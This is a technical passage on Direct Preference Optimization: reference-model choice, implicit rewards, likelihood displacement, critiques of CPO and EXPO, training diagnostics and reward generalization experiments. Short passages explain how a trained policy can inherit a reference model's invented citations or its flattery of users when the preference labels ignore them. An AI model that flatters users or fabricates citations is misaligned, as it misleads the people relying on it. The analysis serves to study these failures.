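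Cho also argues that a large gamma concentrates learning on pairs the reference already ranks correctly. The policy has to match the reference's lead on those pairs but can stay wrong on pairs the reference gets wrong. The argument uses a hinge loss, which is zero once the margin is positive. Cho adds that ordinary DPO, when it starts from the reference, should also have a loss close to zero and learn very little. This doesn't follow, because DPO's logistic loss starts at 0.69 on every pair and initially gives right and wrong pairs the same weight, so the asymmetry appears only as training proceeds.

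Setting gamma to zero removes the reference. Liu and colleagues show that this is equivalent to rewarding the policy for its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, or, up to a constant, penalizing it for moving away from a uniform distribution. In their test on the Mistral model, training without a reference scored 12.84 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.25 for DPO. It also produced longer answers, averaging 745 tokens, against 359 for DPO and 205 before training. The loss without a reference worked best with a beta of 100. At that setting, an advantage of 0.05 in log-odds gives a margin of 5, so a pair has little further effect on training almost as soon as the policy ranks it correctly.

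Methods that drop the reference usually add something in its place. ORPO adds ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers. SimPO divides each log-probability by the answer's length and requires the preferred answer to lead by a fixed margin. In Pan and colleagues' tests, SimPO was clearly better than DPO for two base models (34.7 against 24.8 per cent for the larger) and slightly worse for two instruction-tuned ones. They suggest length explains the difference. The two answers in a pair differed far more in length in the base models' data, where dividing by length would help most. Better results from SimPO than from DPO are therefore weak evidence against using a reference.

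People often argue that the reference protects what the model already knows. Jang and colleagues' results only partly support this. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost accuracy on two tests whether or not its training used a reference, and it lost less with the reference on only one of them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 78.1 per cent to 51.2 with DPO, which uses a reference, and to 56.6 with SimPO, which does not. On a general knowledge test, it fell from 62.4 to 58.1 with DPO and to 54.6 with SimPO.

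Dividing a SimPO model's probabilities by those of its starting checkpoint measures only what training changed, because SimPO's loss does not include this ratio.

### What happens to the reference's faults

DPO moves the policy away from the reference only where the labels favour one answer over another. Suppose the reference invents a citation in 20 per cent of its answers. If annotators don't check citations, and the fault is unrelated to anything they do notice, an ideal policy will invent them at the same rate. If annotators sometimes check, and prefer the answer without an invented citation in 60 per cent of comparisons, the rate falls to 14 per cent at a beta of 1 and 0.4 per cent at a beta of 0.1.

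Faults that appear in both answers of every pair are harder to remove, because comparing the answers cannot reveal them and the KL penalty discourages the policy from dropping them. The implicit reward also fails to detect these faults. If the policy and the reference are equally likely to produce an invented citation, it contributes nothing to the score, and an answer containing it can still score well. By this measure, a policy counts as aligned if it is better than the reference in the respects that annotators noticed.

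The reverse problem arises with a good answer that the reference almost never gives. If its odds are one in a million and people prefer it by a margin of 1, DPO at a beta of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 22,000, so the answer appears only about 2 per cent of the time even though it has the highest implicit reward.

Using a stronger model as the reference instead of the starting checkpoint replaces the checkpoint's faults with the stronger model's. If the stronger model flatters users and the labels neither favor nor penalize flattery, the optimal policy will flatter users as often as the stronger model does, even if the starting checkpoint never did.

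### Choosing among the options

| Reference | For | Against | What to divide by when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Scores begin at zero and record only what training changed | Keeps faults that the labels don't address | The checkpoint |
| Model tuned on preferred answers | The preferred answers are text it might write | Brings in the style of their source | The tuned model |
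| Stronger relative | Can teach more than the labels do | Scores include old differences between the models; an unrelated model can ruin training | The stronger model |
| Moving reference | Lets the policy improve over several rounds | Weakens the anchor, so errors can accumulate | The last round's reference, if it stayed fixed during the round |
| Several references | Averages out the quirks of each | Unstable, and usually no better than one | Their geometric mean, with the training weights |
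| None | Cheaper, and aims directly at what the policy will write | Needs another safeguard against degenerate text | Nothing; use the score in the method's own loss |

When a model's scores matter, the starting checkpoint is the safest reference, and it is sensible to save a copy of it with beta and the exact prompt format. A developer who cares only about the model's answers can compare several references by the text the resulting models produce.

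### The case against an implicit reward

Hu and colleagues argue that the problem is tying the reward to the reference at all. They assume that a good policy writes answers in proportion to the preference distribution $p^*$, as the judge who follows the Luce rule would want. If the reference already equals $p^*$ in the three-answer example (0.09, 0.24 and 0.67), DPO with a beta of 1 still changes the probabilities to 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87, because the labels favour C and the loss falls when C's probability rises relative to the reference.

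A general proof covers every loss that, like those of DPO and IPO, depends only on how much the policy's ratio to the reference differs between two answers. If such a loss improves the policy on prompts where the reference is poor, it must worsen it on prompts where the reference was already optimal. The same penalty applies to both kinds of prompt, so no value of beta avoids the trade-off.

Their alternative, explicit preference optimization (EXPO), fits the labels with the policy's own probabilities and handles the reference separately. One version minimizes

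$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\!\Big(1+\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\Big)\right]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the DPO loss with a beta of 1 and no reference, and $p^*$ minimizes it. The second is ordinary fine-tuning on text sampled from the reference. If the reference already equals $p^*$, both terms have the same minimum and the policy doesn't change. Otherwise, $\lambda$ controls where the policy ends up between the two distributions. A second version uses pairs, and its target is a weighted average of the judges' preference and the reference's. For C against B, judges choose C 73 per cent of the time, and the reference produces C in 25 per cent of the cases where it produces one of the two. With equal weights, the target is 49 per cent.

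In a synthetic test with three answers and a very weak penalty, EXPO reached $p^*$, while DPO and IPO put all the probability on the top answer. When Pythia 2.8B was trained on real dialogues and film reviews, EXPO's texts beat the dataset's preferred ones more often than DPO's or IPO's did, with GPT-4 as the judge.

The theorem's strength depends on its assumption about what makes a policy good. Under the RLHF objective, putting more probability on C is the right response to a higher reward, however good the reference already is. A judge who compares each answer with what the reference would write, as Dumoulin and colleagues suggest, would be evenly split if the reference were already right, and DPO would then leave the policy unchanged. EXPO also brings the Luce rule's bias towards short answers into training, because its first term compares the probabilities of whole answers.

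For the same reason, an EXPO policy does not give a usable score. Its log-probability mixes the judges' preferences with the reference model's tendencies in a proportion that $\lambda$ controls. This log-probability also falls with every additional token. A developer who wants both the policy and a score would have to train an explicit reward model on the same labels.

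## Comparing the reward with what the policy prefers

Unlike an EXPO model, a DPO model supplies both a policy and a score, but the two can disagree about a pair of answers, as they did about B and C in the three-answer example. If $m$ is the reward margin of the preferred answer over the rejected one, then by definition

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}+\frac{m}{\beta}.$$

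The left side is the policy's log-odds for the preferred answer, which are positive when the policy is more likely to write that answer than the rejected one. A positive margin means only that these log-odds are higher than the reference's, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) explains.

Suppose the reference's log-odds for the preferred answer are −15, which makes the rejected answer 3.3 million times as likely. The reward gap in favour of the preferred answer is 1, and beta is 0.1. Under an ideal fit, the implicit reward margin is +1 and the policy's log-odds are −15 + 10 = −5. This margin correctly predicts that 73 per cent of people will choose the preferred answer, but the policy is still 148 times as likely to write the rejected one. The policy would favour the preferred answer only if the reward gap exceeded 1.5 (about 82 per cent agreement) or the developer set beta below 0.067.

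Log-odds of −15 are not extreme for whole answers. If each token lowers an answer's log-probability by half a nat on average, an answer 30 tokens longer than the alternative has log-odds of −15 from the extra length alone.

### Two ranking accuracies

We can therefore compute ranking accuracy with either the implicit reward or the policy's probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* used the policy's probability to measure ranking accuracy for models in wide use in 2024. On the AlpacaFarm validation data, Zephyr-7B-DPO and Tulu-2-DPO-7B gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 42 per cent of pairs, and Gemma-7B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat did so in 40 per cent. Random guessing would get 50 per cent. Dividing each log-probability by the answer's length raised the figures to 53 or 54 per cent, so length explains much of the shortfall.

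The paper also calculated how accurate an ideal fit would be, using the formula above with the log-odds of the raters' votes as the margin. For the middle of a range of betas, the ideal policy ranked between 93 and 99 per cent of pairs correctly. The gap between ideal and actual accuracy is large but hard to interpret, partly because some models, such as Zephyr, had trained on UltraFeedback and not on AlpacaFarm. Also, when the raters were unanimous, the odds are infinite, so the paper substituted a share just below 100 per cent.

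For more direct evidence, the same researchers trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on the HH-RLHF dialogues and tracked individual training pairs. In the Pythia run, the loss fell steadily and the margins grew, mostly on pairs that the reference had already ranked correctly. At the point of lowest validation loss, the policy had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the reference had ranked wrongly.

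They also worked out how low the loss on a pair must fall before the policy prefers the chosen answer. If the reference's log-odds favour the rejected answer by $c$, the threshold is $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$, which is 0.20 in the worked case. The loss on that pair starts at 0.69 and reaches 0.31 at a reward margin of 1, so it can fall by more than half while the policy still prefers the rejected answer. With $c=50$ and the same $\beta$, the threshold is 0.007.

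Liu and colleagues measured both accuracies on UltraFeedback's validation pairs while varying beta. The table shows them as percentages, alongside the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score.

| Beta | Mistral: reward | Mistral: policy | Mistral: score | Tulu 2: reward | Tulu 2: policy | Tulu 2: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 43.5 | 7.57 | – | 43.9 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 71.8 | 49.5 | 14.03 | 77.3 | 46.2 | 9.38 |
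| 0.05 | 74.4 | 51.3 | 13.29 | 77.8 | 48.3 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 74.6 | 54.4 | 16.06 | 76.6 | 53.6 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 75.1 | 60.5 | 16.25 | 75.8 | 60.5 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 76.6 | 70.4 | 12.36 | 75.0 | 68.0 | Degenerate text |

The reward's accuracy barely depends on beta. As beta fell from its largest value to its smallest, the reward's accuracy rose by 4.8 points for Mistral and fell by 2.3 for Tulu 2, while the policy's accuracy rose by more than 20 points for both. The formula predicts this because a smaller beta turns the same reward margin into a larger change in log-odds. At a beta of 0.005, a margin of 1 shifts the log-odds by 200, which outweighs almost any log-odds the reference model assigned, so the policy's ranking of responses approaches the reward's.

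*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* treats the policy's accuracy as more important in practice than the implicit reward's, since users receive samples from the policy. But a policy can write good answers and still do badly on this measure. Suppose 99 per cent of its samples are spread evenly over a million equally good long answers, and 0.1 per cent are one particular bad short answer. Each good answer has a probability of about one in a million, so the policy ranks the bad answer above every good one, with about a thousand times the probability of each, although users see a good answer 990 times as often as the bad one.

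The last row of the table shows the opposite failure, a Tulu model that ranks 68 per cent of pairs correctly but writes degenerate text. The 2024 paper found a milder version of this in Pythia 2.8B. Early in training, while the policy was still close to its reference, its ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, as the policy moved further from the reference, its accuracy kept rising but its win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving.

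### How the margin grows while both probabilities fall

The margin is a difference between the two answers' rewards, so it can grow while the policy becomes less likely to write either answer. In the three-answer example, suppose the data compare only C with B, and beta is 1. A policy with probabilities of 0.895, 0.055 and 0.05 for A, B and C gives C half its reference probability and B less than a fifth of its reference probability. The margin is 1, as the labels on this pair require, but the probability taken from B and C has gone to A, the worst answer.

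Gradient descent can produce such a result because both answers depend on the same parameters. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $g_w-g_l$, so to a first approximation

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\;\propto\;\|g_w\|^2-g_w\!\cdot g_l,\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\;\propto\;g_w\!\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2.$$

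If $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 3 and their inner product is 1.5, the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 0.5 units and that of the rejected answer falls by 7.5, so the difference between them grows by 7. This happens when the two answers share much of their text, because lowering one then lowers the other. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves a related result, in which the similarity of the gradients determines the direction of the changes and the starting probabilities determine their size.

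A fall in the preferred answers' probability can also be correct. In the three-answer example, when beta is 0.1 and the reference writes both answers in every pair, the ideal policy almost always writes C. But A is the preferred answer in 47 per cent of pairs and B in another 37 per cent. The average implicit reward is −1.08 for preferred answers and −1.46 for rejected ones. A perfect fit thus lowers the log-probability of the preferred answers by an average of 10.8, because most of them were only the better of two mediocre answers.

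If the preferred answers follow the reference's distribution, as they roughly do after the reference is fine-tuned on them, their average log-ratio is minus the KL divergence from the reference to the policy, so it cannot be positive. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an earlier paper that concluded from this that DPO inevitably makes preferred answers less likely. The argument applies only to the average, and the best answers can still become more likely.

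The probability of an answer may also rise before it falls. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step raises an answer's probability when the answer's true chance of winning exceeds the chance the model predicts. At the start, the model predicts 50 per cent for every answer. In the example, B wins 62 per cent of its comparisons, so a model that can adjust each answer separately first raises B's probability, then lowers it almost to zero as probability shifts to C.

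### What recent training runs show

Real runs show the same rise and fall, but we can't tell from them how much of it is harmless. In the experiment in *Stable Preference Optimization*, the log-probability of the preferred answers rose slowly and then fell, while that of the rejected answers fell throughout. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that both log-probabilities can fall when Pythia-410M is trained on HH-RLHF, even as the two kinds of answer become better separated. The largest drops were in answers that were already improbable.

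*ACPO* (2026) reports results for a model that reads both images and text. Under DPO, the implicit reward of the preferred answers rose at first, then fell markedly after step 1,000 and ended near +2, while that of the rejected answers fell to −25. A reward of +2 means that the policy was still more likely than the reference to write the preferred answers, although the paper presents the decline as likelihood displacement, the usual name for falling probabilities. The reward had fallen from a peak during the run, which is clear only when the raw log-ratios are compared with their starting value of zero. Under ACPO's own method, which weakens the pressure on the preferred answers, their reward stayed near +10 and that of the rejected answers near −20. The margin was therefore about 30, slightly above DPO's 27.

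Researchers disagree about where the lost probability goes. *Gradient-Gated DPO* finds that it concentrates on outputs the model is already confident in, an effect known as squeezing. Won and colleagues instead propose that when the change needed to fit the labels favours a wide range of answers, learning it spreads the policy's probability more evenly and makes the answers that the reference had learnt to expect less likely. They find that instruction-following datasets typically involve such broad changes, and that learning them is associated with better instruction following, while narrower changes help with factual questions. Both mechanisms lower the two logged probabilities, so to tell them apart a developer needs to sample several answers to the same prompt and check whether they have become more alike, which indicates squeezing, or more varied, which indicates spreading.

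*Rethinking DPO* (2025) warns that when the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers both fall, probability moves to answers outside the training data. This is true, but the amount that moves may be tiny. A particular 200-token answer may have a probability of around 10⁻⁶⁰, so lowering it adds almost nothing to the probability of other answers. The fall matters only if the policy has also become less likely to produce the many similar answers that it might actually write. Liu and colleagues found some sign of such a broad shift. DPO lowered token probabilities in general, and the token that ends an answer was among those it lowered most, which made answers longer.

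*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) says the theory of displacement is still incomplete, and the proposed remedies vary accordingly. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) penalizes the answer that the reference would give if it always chose its most probable next token, but only while the policy is still more likely to write the rejected answer than the preferred one. Whether the penalty applies to a pair therefore depends on the policy's log-odds, not the reward margin.

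### The claim of conditional equivalence

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argue that the difference between the two orders undermines DPO's theoretical basis. In their view, the derivation of DPO assumes that the optimal RLHF policy is more likely to write the preferred answer than the rejected one, for every pair in the data. This holds when

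$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}>-\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

In the worked case the right side is −10, so a reference with log-odds of −15 violates the condition. Yang and colleagues define an "undesirable solution space" as the set of policies whose log-odds for the preferred answer are negative but higher than the reference's. They argue that DPO can get stuck there because its gradient weakens. Their main theorem is that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if every pair satisfies the condition.

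The worked case is a counterexample, because the two methods agree although the condition fails. RLHF's optimal policy has log-odds of −15 + 1/0.1, or −5. DPO's expected loss is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds of the labels, which is 1, so its optimal policy also has log-odds of −5. This shared optimum lies inside the undesirable region, which runs from −15 to 0. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* had already proved the general formula for both methods with no condition on the reference. Yang and colleagues use the same log-odds for DPO's optimum in their appendix, when they compare it with their new method.

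The mistake is in the second half of the proof. The first half assumes labels in their true proportions, with some people choosing each answer. The second half finds that raising the margin slightly above RLHF's optimum lowers the loss, but it counts only the labels that favour the preferred answer. In the worked case, raising the margin from 1 to 1.1 lowers the loss on those labels, which are 73 per cent of the total, from 0.313 to 0.287, but raises it on the other 27 per cent from 1.313 to 1.387. The expected loss rises from 0.5822 to 0.5832, so RLHF's optimum is also DPO's optimum.

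This step in the proof also does not use the violated condition. If the step were valid, it would show that DPO and RLHF disagree even on pairs that satisfy the condition, which contradicts the first half.

Yang and colleagues explain in an appendix what they mean by equivalence. They accept that the algebra behind DPO holds whatever the reference prefers. They say the objectives differ because DPO always pushes the log-odds up towards infinity, while RLHF's optimum can be negative. But DPO has an infinite optimum only when the labels are unanimous, and then it has one with every reference. If the labels appear in their true proportions, the two methods have the same optimum whatever the reference. If each pair has a single label and the true reward gap is finite, their optima differ whatever the reference. In both cases, the condition on the reference does not determine whether the methods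 are equivalent.

Yang and colleagues' claim that the gradient is small when the reference strongly favours the rejected answer has a similar flaw. When training starts from the reference, every pair begins with a weight of one half, whatever the reference prefers, and the weight shrinks only as the margin grows. In the worked case, the weight would be 0.18 when the policy assigns the two answers equal probability. If the reference's log-odds were −47, it would be 0.009. With one label per pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so an unrestricted model would eventually pass the point of equal probability. A real run may stop long before then, which is the premature satisfaction that Yuan and colleagues described.

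### What survives of the condition

The inequality is still a useful test of whether the optimal policy that DPO and RLHF share will be more likely to write the preferred answer than the rejected one. Yang and colleagues concede in a second appendix that RLHF's optimal policy is more likely to write the rejected answer in the same cases. They say that RLHF does this transparently, whereas DPO's loss curve gives no warning. They are right about the loss curve, but an explicit reward model's loss gives no warning either.

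They report that 45.5 per cent of pairs violate the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at a beta of 0.1. The reference's log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.7, while the average correction from the reward was only 0.20. At this beta, that correction implies an average reward gap of 0.02, at which people would choose the preferred answer 50.5 per cent of the time. The reward scores were probably not in units of log-odds, in which case the 45.5 per cent are mostly pairs on which the reference favours the rejected answer.

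For the same data, the share of violations depends heavily on beta and on the scale of the rewards. As a rough estimate, if the log-odds are normally distributed with the reported spread and every pair has a reward gap of 1, the share falls to about 37 per cent at a beta of 0.1 and about 1 per cent at 0.01.

### Forcing the policy to agree

Yang and colleagues' remedy is constrained preference optimization (CPO). It adds a bonus to the RLHF objective, equal to a coefficient gamma times the policy's average log-odds for the preferred answers. In the loss, this becomes a number that the reward margin has to exceed:

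$$-\log\sigma\!\left(m-\gamma\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

The exact derivation uses the optimal policy's probabilities in the brackets, but CPO substitutes the reference's to keep the target fixed during training. The paper's bound on the resulting error holds only if gamma is less than about 0.18 times beta, and gamma usually has to be far smaller than that. The experiments use a gamma of 0.25, which would require a beta of at least 1.4.

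A bigger difficulty is that the bracket exceeds 10⁶⁰ for a 200-token answer with a probability of 0.5 per token. Every pair would then keep its full weight throughout training, and the loss would push the log-odds up without limit. The experiments presumably use something milder, such as probabilities per token or the constant margin described in an appendix.

Whatever the exact form, CPO did better than DPO in the paper's tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

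| Test | DPO | SimPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | 25.1 | 25.9 | 26.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 28.9 | 30.0 | 32.6 |
| IFEval, strict | 34.0 | 33.8 | 35.1 |

CPO's lead over DPO is clearly larger than the noise only on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, where the 90 per cent intervals are 27.2 to 30.4 for DPO and 30.7 to 35.0 for CPO.

Yang and colleagues provide stronger evidence from references they deliberately degraded. They fine-tuned the model on the rejected answers from 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the data, then used the result as the starting point and reference for training on the rest. DPO's length-adjusted win rates were 17.2, 15.5 and 16.0 per cent, and CPO's were 27.6, 27.4 and 24.3 per cent. CPO also moved more pairs out of the undesirable region than DPO did. A developer whose reference has been trained on poor answers may therefore gain a lot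 from a more demanding target.

It is less clear that the gain depends on CPO's formula. Lowering beta also moves a policy further from its reference, and the comparison does not include DPO at several betas. CPO did beat a simpler method that adjusts the reference as HyPO does (win rates of 34.0 and 23.9 per cent). However, the paper tuned gamma on the same benchmark, and win rates dropped to about 26 per cent when gamma was 0.15 or less. A stricter version, E-CPOC, sets a minimum for the log-odds of every preferred answer, but Yang and colleagues have not tested it. Its guarantee assumes that labels appear in their true proportions, and DPO already matches RLHF under that assumption.

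Forcing the policy to agree with the labels makes the implicit reward a less accurate measure of how many people prefer an answer. Suppose that 73 per cent of judges prefer one answer and the loss subtracts 1 from the margin, whichever answer a label favours. The expected loss is then lowest at a reward margin of 1.65, which predicts that 84 per cent of people prefer that answer. CPO's implicit reward therefore exaggerates agreement, by an amount that changes from pair to pair unless the subtracted margin is constant. If a long answer is better than a short one, the constraint also requires the policy to give that exact long text a higher probability than the short one, although the earlier example of a million good answers shows that this is unnecessary.

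### What to log during training

A developer cannot distinguish these cases from the loss and the average margin alone, and should record the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers separately. Dividing each reward by beta gives the change in that answer's log-probability since the start of training, if training started from the reference model. The developer should also log both ranking accuracies, preferably on held-out pairs, and the average log-probability per token, because totals depend heavily on length. Every few hundred steps, the developer should sample new answers, measure their length and their variety on a repeated prompt, and judge their quality.

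| Pattern | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred reward rises, rejected reward falls | The policy is moving towards the preferred answers | Confirm it on samples |
| Both rewards fall, the margin grows, samples improve | The policy has found better answers than most of those in the data, or has spread its probability more widely | Carry on; the fall alone is no fault |
| Both rewards fall, the margin grows, samples get worse | Probability has moved to bad answers that the pairs don't cover | Return to an earlier checkpoint, raise beta, or add pairs written by the current policy |
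| Preferred reward falls from a peak but stays above zero | The preferred answers are still likelier than under the reference | Compare samples from the peak with later ones |
| Reward accuracy rises, policy accuracy stays near 50 per cent | The reference's order persists, as expected at a high beta | Keep the score; lower beta only if the samples need it |
| Policy accuracy rises, win rate falls | The policy has moved too far from the reference | Stop earlier or raise beta |

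Yuan and colleagues track the policy's average log-odds on only those pairs where the reference favoured the rejected answer. The reference never changes, so this group stays the same throughout training. An average over the whole dataset can rise because the policy has grown more certain about pairs that the reference already ranked correctly. Within this group, a rise means that the policy is correcting the reference, and how far the average is below zero shows how much of the reference's order remains.

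## Testing the reward on new answers

Training logs show how well the implicit reward ranks pairs from its own dataset, but people later apply it to answers that cover other subjects, use different wording or come from other models. A ranking accuracy of 65 per cent on such answers is hard to judge without a comparison. If an explicit reward model trained from the same checkpoint on the same pairs reaches 75 per cent, the pairs contained information that the implicit reward failed to carry over to the new answers. If the explicit model also reaches 65 per cent, the labels or the amount of data may be limiting accuracy.

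A useful test therefore starts by training both models with the same loss until they fit the training pairs equally well, with several random seeds each. It then compares them on several sets of pairs:

| Test pairs | What they check |
|---|---|
| New prompts from the training dataset | Whether the score learned more than the training pairs themselves |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | Whether the ranking depends on particular words |
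| Another subject, such as mathematics or code | Whether the preference carries over |
| Answers from the models that the score will judge | Whether it works where people will use it |

Each set also needs simple baselines. Chance accuracy is 50 per cent, with ties counted as half. Always choosing the longer answer shows how accurate a ranking based only on length would be. Ranking by the policy's probability and, separately, by the reference's shows what the ratio adds over either probability alone.

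With 200 pairs, the standard error of an accuracy is about 3 points, and running more seeds does not reduce it. Using 1,000 pairs reduces it to about 1.5 points.

### How an update reaches other answers

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, ran a matched comparison of this kind and proposed an explanation for the differences. Both models turn text into hidden representations, lists of numbers that summarize what the network has read so far. The explicit model reads the whole answer and takes a weighted sum of the final list, so its reward is $\langle u,h_{x,y}\rangle$, where $u$ holds the learned weights. If training changes only those weights, a small step on one pair changes the reward of another answer $\bar y$, to a prompt $\bar x$, in proportion to

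$$\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\rangle.$$

Training on a pair of answers raises the reward of a new answer if the new answer's representation is more similar to the preferred answer's than to the rejected one's. Language models tend to represent texts with similar meanings in similar ways, so training can change the reward of an answer that shares no words with the pair.

The implicit reward learns token by token. Suppose that training changes only the last layer, which turns representations into token probabilities. Each position $k$ in the new answer then interacts with each position $l$ in a training answer $v$. The interaction is the similarity of the two contexts, multiplied by

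$$\rho_{k,l}=\mathbb 1[\bar y_k=v_l]-\pi_\theta(\bar y_k\mid x,v_{<l})-\pi_\theta(v_l\mid \bar x,\bar y_{<k})+\sum_{t}\pi_\theta(t\mid \bar x,\bar y_{<k})\,\pi_\theta(t\mid x,v_{<l}).$$

The first term is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise. If the tokens match, $\rho$ is positive. If they differ but each would be a likely choice in the other's place, $\rho$ is usually negative, because raising the probability of one token lowers that of the other. Interactions with the preferred answer add to the new answer's reward, and those with the rejected answer subtract from it.

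In this example, a prompt has four one-word answers, and the model trains on a single pair in which "yes" beats "no". The changes below are in arbitrary units.

| Answer | Probability before the step | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (preferred) | 0.4 | +0.8 |
| Sure | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| No (rejected) | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Never | 0.1 | −0.2 |

"Sure" means the same as "yes" here, but its reward falls by exactly as much as the reward for "never". The only representation involved is the prompt's, which is the same for all four answers and so cannot encode which words mean the same thing.

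Razin and colleagues prove that this continues however long training lasts. On pairs of tokens that never appeared as training answers, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at 50 per cent. The explicit model eventually gets right every such pair that the widest-margin separator of the training representations gets right. The theorem assumes that the representations stay fixed, every answer is one token long, both models can fit the training pairs perfectly and the learning rate is small.

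Real training breaks the first two assumptions. Nearly every token in a long answer will have appeared somewhere in the training data. Training the whole network can also move the prompt's representation in a direction that favours "yes", which should raise "sure" too if the model's last layer treats the two words alike. Only experiments can show how much these effects help.

### Agreement in other words

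In the simplest experiment, the prompts asked a model whether it agreed with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four preferred answers that expressed agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected ones that expressed disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". They trained both kinds of reward model on 80 prompts, starting from four small language models and updating all the parameters. Then they tested the models on the original answers and on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

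| Answers | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and new | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | New | 100% | 1.9% |

The perfect scores on new prompts mean little, because the answers were the ones used in training. The failure on paraphrases is more surprising, because the theorem predicts an even split, but the implicit reward was almost always higher for disagreement.

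The wording of the paraphrases may explain the 2 per cent accuracy. Both paraphrases of agreement begin with "My", which in training began half of the rejected answers and none of the preferred ones. A score that had learned to penalize that opening would rank the paraphrases backwards. If so, the experiment is good evidence that the implicit reward relies on particular tokens, but 2 per cent is not a typical accuracy on paraphrases, and other openings might have given a very different figure. The explicit model could have used the same misleading cue, but it ranked every pair correctly.

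### Chat, mathematics and code

The larger experiments used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with three seeds each. Razin and colleagues trained one set of reward models on 2,000 UltraFeedback chat pairs and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 paraphrased and translated the chat test answers. The researchers checked 40 paraphrases by hand and found that 39 kept the original meaning. They also tested on the mathematics and code pairs in *RewardBench* (2024). The table gives average ranking accuracy in per cent, on 200 pairs per test set.

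| Test pairs | Chat-trained: explicit | Chat-trained: implicit | Maths-trained: explicit | Maths-trained: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| – paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| – in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| – in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| *RewardBench* mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
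| *RewardBench* code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After chat training, the explicit model was more accurate than the implicit reward on every version of the chat pairs. These results only partly support Razin and colleagues' conclusion that implicit rewards are less robust to changes of wording. The implicit reward was already 10.6 points behind on the original pairs. Paraphrasing barely changed that gap, lowering the explicit model's accuracy by 6.5 points and the implicit reward's by 6.7. Translation narrowed it, lowering the explicit model's accuracy by about 10 points and the implicit reward's by about 3. The researchers attribute the gap on the original pairs to wording as well, since new answers are always worded differently from the training answers.

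The mathematics results are clearer. Both kinds of model reached 97 per cent accuracy on new RewardMATH pairs, but on the other set of mathematics pairs, the explicit model reached 99 per cent and the implicit reward fell to chance.

On code, the implicit reward did better after either kind of training. Its sensitivity to particular tokens may have helped, since many of the code pairs differ in only one or two tokens, as *RewardBench* explains. The chat-trained implicit reward also did much better on the benchmark's mathematics pairs, at 73.7 per cent against 51.3. A length baseline and the reference model's own ranking would help to show whether the score tracks correct mathematics or something that happens to accompany it. Razin and colleagues leave open when and why implicit rewards do better.

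An implicit reward without a reference model showed the same pattern as the ordinary one, so dividing by the reference does not explain the gap. A third kind of reward model scores an answer by the probability the language model gives to "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. It behaved much like the explicit model, reaching 71.4 per cent on the chat pairs and 91.8 on the second set of mathematics pairs, so the explicit model's advantage does not depend on having a separate output layer.

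### Checking a solution without being able to find it

Razin and colleagues prove that a policy's implicit reward can rank answers correctly without the policy first learning to write correct ones. The implicit reward can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the policy's chance of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. Any positive margin is enough for ranking. With $\beta$ and $\delta$ both at 0.01, the factor is 2.7, so a policy could rank every pair correctly even if its chance of writing a correct answer had risen only from one in a billion to less than three in a billion. This counts against some researchers' earlier suggestion that implicit rewards do worse because the same model has to judge answers and write them, and so might have to learn to write correct answers first where that is harder than checking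 them.

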